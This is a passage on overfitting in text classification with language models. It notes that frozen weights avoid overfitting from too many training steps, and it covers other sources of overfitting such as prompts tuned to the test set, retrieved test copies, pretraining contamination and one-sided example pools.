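Leaving the weights unchanged prevents one kind of overfitting, caused by too many training steps on a task's labelled texts. Nobody has to choose when to stop training, and a fall like the one from 0.952 to 0.918 cannot happen while the model, prompt and pool stay the same. This is especially convenient for a project with too few labels to set any aside for choosing a stopping point. A project with development texts can get most of the same protection for a fine-tuned model by stopping training when the score on those texts begins to fall.

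The other four kinds don't depend on training for the task, so they affect prompted and fine-tuned models alike. A user can fit the prompt to the test set, retrieve copies of test texts, use a model whose pretraining data included the answers, or fill the pool with examples that share one dataset's peculiarities. Copies and one-sided pools are easier to correct with prompting than with fine-tuning, since the user can delete or replace examples without retraining the model. Contamination from pretraining is harder to fix, because the user can't remove a test set from a model's weights and has to find new test texts or another model.
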